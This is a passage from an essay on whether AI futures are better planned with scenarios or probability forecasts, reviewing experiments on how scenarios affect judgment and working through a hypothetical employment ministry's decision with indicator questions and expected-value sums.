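
"Surprising" produced much wider ranges than "plausible" or "probable", for both deaths and house prices. "Plausible" and "probable" gave similar results. They didn't differ reliably for deaths, and for house prices the difference was statistically significant only in a one-sided test. If readers of AI scenarios are like these volunteers, many will take "plausible" to mean something close to "probable", and will infer a probability even when the scenario doesn't give one. Derbyshire and colleagues recommend asking for surprising outcomes instead. This does get people to consider a wider range of outcomes, but a wider range isn't necessarily better.

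### The case for using scenarios on AI

Vipul Naik (2014), in *Claim*, a post he wrote while studying forecasting for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that scenarios were a better tool than numerical forecasts for understanding AI, mainly because people disagreed so widely. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky expected AI that could improve itself within one to ten decades, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought a few thousand years more reasonable. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, considered it unreasonable to be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. Naik thought that, with so much uncertainty, people would be better prepared if they worked out what several different futures would mean.

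Muehlhauser's rule is itself a numerical forecast, since it gives AI at least a 30% chance of taking more than 30 years to arrive and at least a 30% chance of arriving within 100 years. A forecaster who is deeply uncertain can still state a probability distribution, though it will be wide.

Naik also argued that experts who haven't thought about a question give numbers that seem more precise than they are, whereas writing a detailed scenario forces them to think about how the issues connect. The surveys in which researchers gave much later dates for "every occupation" than for "every task" support the first claim. He admitted that scenario writers may "fall into their own make-believe world". He also noted that fields with long horizons, such as climate and energy, rely on scenarios. But he conceded that people may prefer scenarios partly because they are afraid of being proved wrong, which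 makes the method's popularity weak evidence that it works.

To cover a century, he suggested writing scenarios that cover 10 to 15 years, then writing new ones that branch from each, and so on. With three branches each time, there would be 27 stories by the third period, though some might merge. He still wanted people to record numerical forecasts for the near and medium term so that they could learn from their mistakes.

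One reader replied that this was a false choice and asked why people shouldn't do both. Another suggested asking more specifically when computers would become better AI developers than people. Twelve years later, Clark gave a similar event a 60% probability.

Sarma and colleagues give similar advice to the American government. They recommend treating forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools" and planning for futures that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially those nobody has prepared for. They warn against planning only for comfortable futures that seem probable. They note that military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

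They also match the timing of each policy to the evidence it needs. Safety and security measures should follow what AI systems can do, help for workers can follow changes in the job market, and investment in innovation should continue regardless of the forecasts. Governments should decide in advance what would make them reconsider. Suggested triggers include AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research.

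The second trigger may be close, since by Anthropic's count Claude was already leading 26% of such work there in August 2026. But "leading" work may not be the same as "substantially automating" it, and a government that had adopted this trigger would need to decide, before the figure reached 50%, whether the first counts as the second.

### What a choice without probabilities assumes

Suppose the employment ministry is considering a new computer system for benefit claims. A full-sized one costs 10 million and would avoid 50 million of emergency spending in a sudden wave. A small one costs 2 million and would avoid 26 million. Neither would save anything in the other three stories. The table shows the net gain in millions:

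| Choice | Sudden wave | Any other story |
|---|---|---|
| Full-sized system | +40 | −10 |
| Small system | +24 | −2 |
| No new system | 0 | 0 |

A planner looking for a robust policy would choose the small system, since it does well in the sudden wave and loses little otherwise. The planner doesn't have to state a probability for the sudden wave, but by making this choice acts as if it were within a certain range. If the probability is p, the expected gain in millions is 50p − 10 from the full system and 26p − 2 from the small one. The small system is therefore the best choice only when p is between about 8% and one third. Above that range the full system is better, and below it having no new system is better.

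Choosing which scenarios to write also requires judging how likely they are. The planners Sarma and colleagues describe prepare for a war over Taiwan and not for an invasion from space because they judge the war to be much likelier. Calling a scenario "plausible" involves the same judgment. Ministries have limited money, so they have to rank scenarios by likelihood as well as by the damage they would do.

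Scenario planners are right, however, that the ministry doesn't need a precise figure, since it would choose the small system at either 12% or 25%. Some policies can be chosen without any probabilities because they are at least as good as the alternatives in every scenario, but such policies are presumably rare among those that cost a lot of money.

### What the exercises do to people's judgment

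Planners often claim that considering several scenarios makes people less overconfident. Schoemaker reported two experiments on this in *Multiple scenario development* (1993). MBA students estimated quantities related to a strategic issue of their choice, such as a company's market share, and gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the true figure. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges. He argued that scenarios use one bias, the conjunction fallacy, to offset another, people's tendency to set their ranges too narrowly. But he had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges just because he asked them twice.

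Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) got a different result in a later experiment with a control group, reported in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*. They had 186 people read one scenario, two scenarios or none, then forecast a quantity such as Chicago's murder rate over the next 50 years. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts, and two conflicting scenarios raised confidence as much as one. The number and type of scenarios did affect the ranges people gave, so how confident people feel is partly separate from how narrow a range they give.

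Phadnis and colleagues tested the method in three one-day workshops at American transport agencies, where executives and officials judged investments such as highways, ports and rail lines over a 30-year horizon. A few days beforehand, each participant said which investments the agency should make and how sure they were. The researchers assigned participants to scenarios at random, after balancing the groups by type of employer. In the morning, each group discussed its scenario and voted on the investments with poker chips. In the afternoon, everyone compared the results from all the scenarios.

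The first workshop produced 343 pairs of judgments from before and after. In 55% of the pairs, the experts changed their recommendation or their confidence in it, but they were "highly certain" 158 times before and 157 times after. In the second workshop, experts changed 69% of their judgments, but average confidence rose only from 81.1% to 81.4%. Nobody can yet tell whether 81% was too high, because the outcomes are decades away.

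The results of the morning session are a reason to worry about reading only one AI scenario. The questionnaire asked experts what the agency should do in general, not what it should do if their scenario came true. When experts in the second workshop changed their minds about an investment their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were in favour of the investment. When the group had found the investment wasteful, 69% of the changes were against it. The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random, so being given one was no evidence of how likely it was. Some experts may have learned about a use or a risk they had overlooked, but others had probably started treating their scenario as the forecast. Experts who had been certain at the start changed only 37% of their judgments.

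In the third workshop, 27 experts chose between more and less flexible strategies. The share of recommendations for the least flexible, building specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for a more flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. Scenario planners hope for this kind of shift. But the agencies were using the workshops to make real plans, so none had a control group, and a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect.

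*When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) describes an experiment in which scenarios made decisions worse. Sixty-eight business students received 20 weeks of sales figures for six phones and tablets, then forecast the next week's demand for each product and divided a factory's capacity of 750 units among the products. Some students also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, in mild or strong language. The researchers had generated the sales figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so they knew the best possible forecast.

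| Group | Average forecast error | Chance of having enough stock | Expected sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 units | 44.9% | 665 units |
| Mild scenarios | 24.3 units | 42.2% | 628 units |
| Strong scenarios | 23.4 units | 42.6% | 643 units |

The students apparently paid attention to whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure and discounted the other. For products with steadier sales, the last week's demand should have had almost no effect on the forecasts, but each unit above the average raised them by about 1.1 units without scenarios and 1.5 units with them. The scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence either. The students who read them still rated their usefulness for forecasting above 4 out of 5.

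This was a harsh test, because the scenarios contained no real information about demand, whereas a good AI scenario might tell readers something true. But readers of AI scenarios could make a similar mistake. Someone who reads a fast scenario and a slow one in the week of an impressive model release might remember only the fast one.

The most favourable evidence for scenarios comes from Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. They asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and great uncertainty. Everyone used a computer tool, with one version presenting the future as scenarios and the other as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often, largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures. Whether that improves a decision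 depends on how likely those futures are. For general AI it may well be an advantage, since an unprepared government could suffer far more than one that had prepared unnecessarily.

### Questions that show which future is arriving

Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenarios with probability forecasts. They write that even the best forecasters' predictions become hard to tell from random guesses three to five years ahead. Scenario planners can describe distant futures but can't say which one will happen. Scoblic and Tetlock suggest writing long-run scenarios, then finding clusters of short-term questions whose answers would point towards one scenario or another.

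Their example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, from "triumphant" to "imploding". Signs of a triumphant China might include the country taking control of the island of Itu Aba by the end of 2020, its economy growing by more than 10% in 2023, and its state broadcaster overtaking Voice of America among African viewers. Each question about such signs has to pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future should be able to answer it without asking what it means.

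Intelligence agencies have long watched for warning signs such as large troop movements. Scoblic and Tetlock think forecast questions are better. A varied set of questions keeps people from relying too much on one sign, and planners can act when the probability of an event rises instead of waiting for it to happen.

Some signs are much more informative than others. Suppose a planner gives a triumphant China a 25% chance, and thinks growth above 10% in 2023 has a 5% chance in that future and a 0.5% chance in the others. If growth turns out lower, which is nearly certain, her probability of a triumphant China falls only from 25% to about 24%. Scoblic and Tetlock's rule is to watch whether the answers trend in the same direction. To work out how far to change her mind, the planner also needs conditional probabilities.

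*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a method from RAND and Metaculus by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, makes combining scenarios and forecasts part of regular planning. Planners break each scenario down into the forces that drive it and the signals that would reveal them. They turn the signals into forecasting questions and keep those with the highest "value of information", meaning those whose answers would most improve a decision. They then use the forecasts to update the scenarios, and re-examine their assumptions when an answer surprises them.

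The Forecasting Research Institute takes a similar approach with conditional trees. An expert names a near-term event that would greatly change their view of a distant outcome, then estimates how likely the event is and how likely the outcome would be with and without it. The expert can then do the same for a second event along each branch.

Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts that are conditional on policies, such as how soon general AI would arrive under different levels of investment. Such forecasts are easy to misread. Suppose a licensing law would cut the chance of a sudden wave by a quarter, from 40% to 30% if AI is advancing fast and from 4% to 3% if it is advancing slowly. Suppose also that fast and slow progress are equally likely, but that parliament has an 80% chance of passing the law if progress is fast and only 20% if it is slow. The chance of a sudden wave is then about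 25% given the law and 11% without it. Both forecasts are correct, but a minister who read the difference between them as the law's effect would conclude that the law made a sudden wave more likely. Forecasters can avoid this by estimating the law's effect separately for fast and slow progress.

### One AI scenario, from story to plan

The employment ministry can now return to its sudden wave. It first needs a definition, such as "new benefit claims from office workers double within two years, at some point before 2034". Its planners then choose an indicator based on Sarma and colleagues' first trigger:

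> Will a named testing institute report by 31 December 2027 that a single AI system, without human help, completed at least 20 of 40 software projects that would each take a professional three weeks or more?

They add a second question, which matters only if the answer to the first is yes: will at least a tenth of large employers tell the national statistics office in 2028 that they have cut office jobs because of AI? Suppose forecasters give the first question a 30% chance of a yes, and the second a 60% chance if the first is a yes. The full tree might look like this:

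| Long projects by end of 2027? | Job cuts in 2028? | Chance of this branch | Chance of a sudden wave on it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 70% | 12.6% |
| Yes | No | 12% | 20% | 2.4% |
| No | Not asked | 70% | 5% | 3.5% |

The contributions add up to 18.5%, which is below one third, so the ministry should build the small system. This is the same choice that the search for a robust policy led to. But if the answer to the first question is yes, the chance of a sudden wave rises to 50% (15% out of 30%), and the full system becomes the better choice.

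If enlarging the small system later costs 8 million, the ministry can build it now and enlarge it in January 2028 only if the answer is yes. The expected gain from this plan is

0.3 × (0.50 × 50 − 10) + 0.7 × (0.05 × 26 − 2) = 4.0 million,

compared with 2.8 million from building the small system and leaving it alone, and an expected loss of 0.75 million from building the full system at once. The indicator question is therefore worth about 1.2 million to the ministry. Waiting for the second answer as well would add about 0.4 million, if there would still be time to enlarge the system.

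Answering some questions that attract more attention would not help this ministry decide what to build. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI company will announce by the end of 2027 that it has built general AI, and that the chance of a sudden wave is 22% if one does and 15% if none does. The ministry would build the small system either way.

The ministry may not have to wait for the first answer either. If forecasters have raised the chance of a yes to 80% by the middle of 2027 and the other figures stay the same, the chance of a sudden wave becomes 41% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5%). A ministry whose builders need the order by July could then enlarge the system immediately.

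The planners would have to guess many of these figures, especially the chances of a sudden wave on each branch. But the decision to enlarge after a yes depends mainly on whether the chance of a sudden wave would then be above one third. People who put that chance at 40% and 60% can agree on the plan, while someone who puts it at 25% should oppose the enlargement and explain why.
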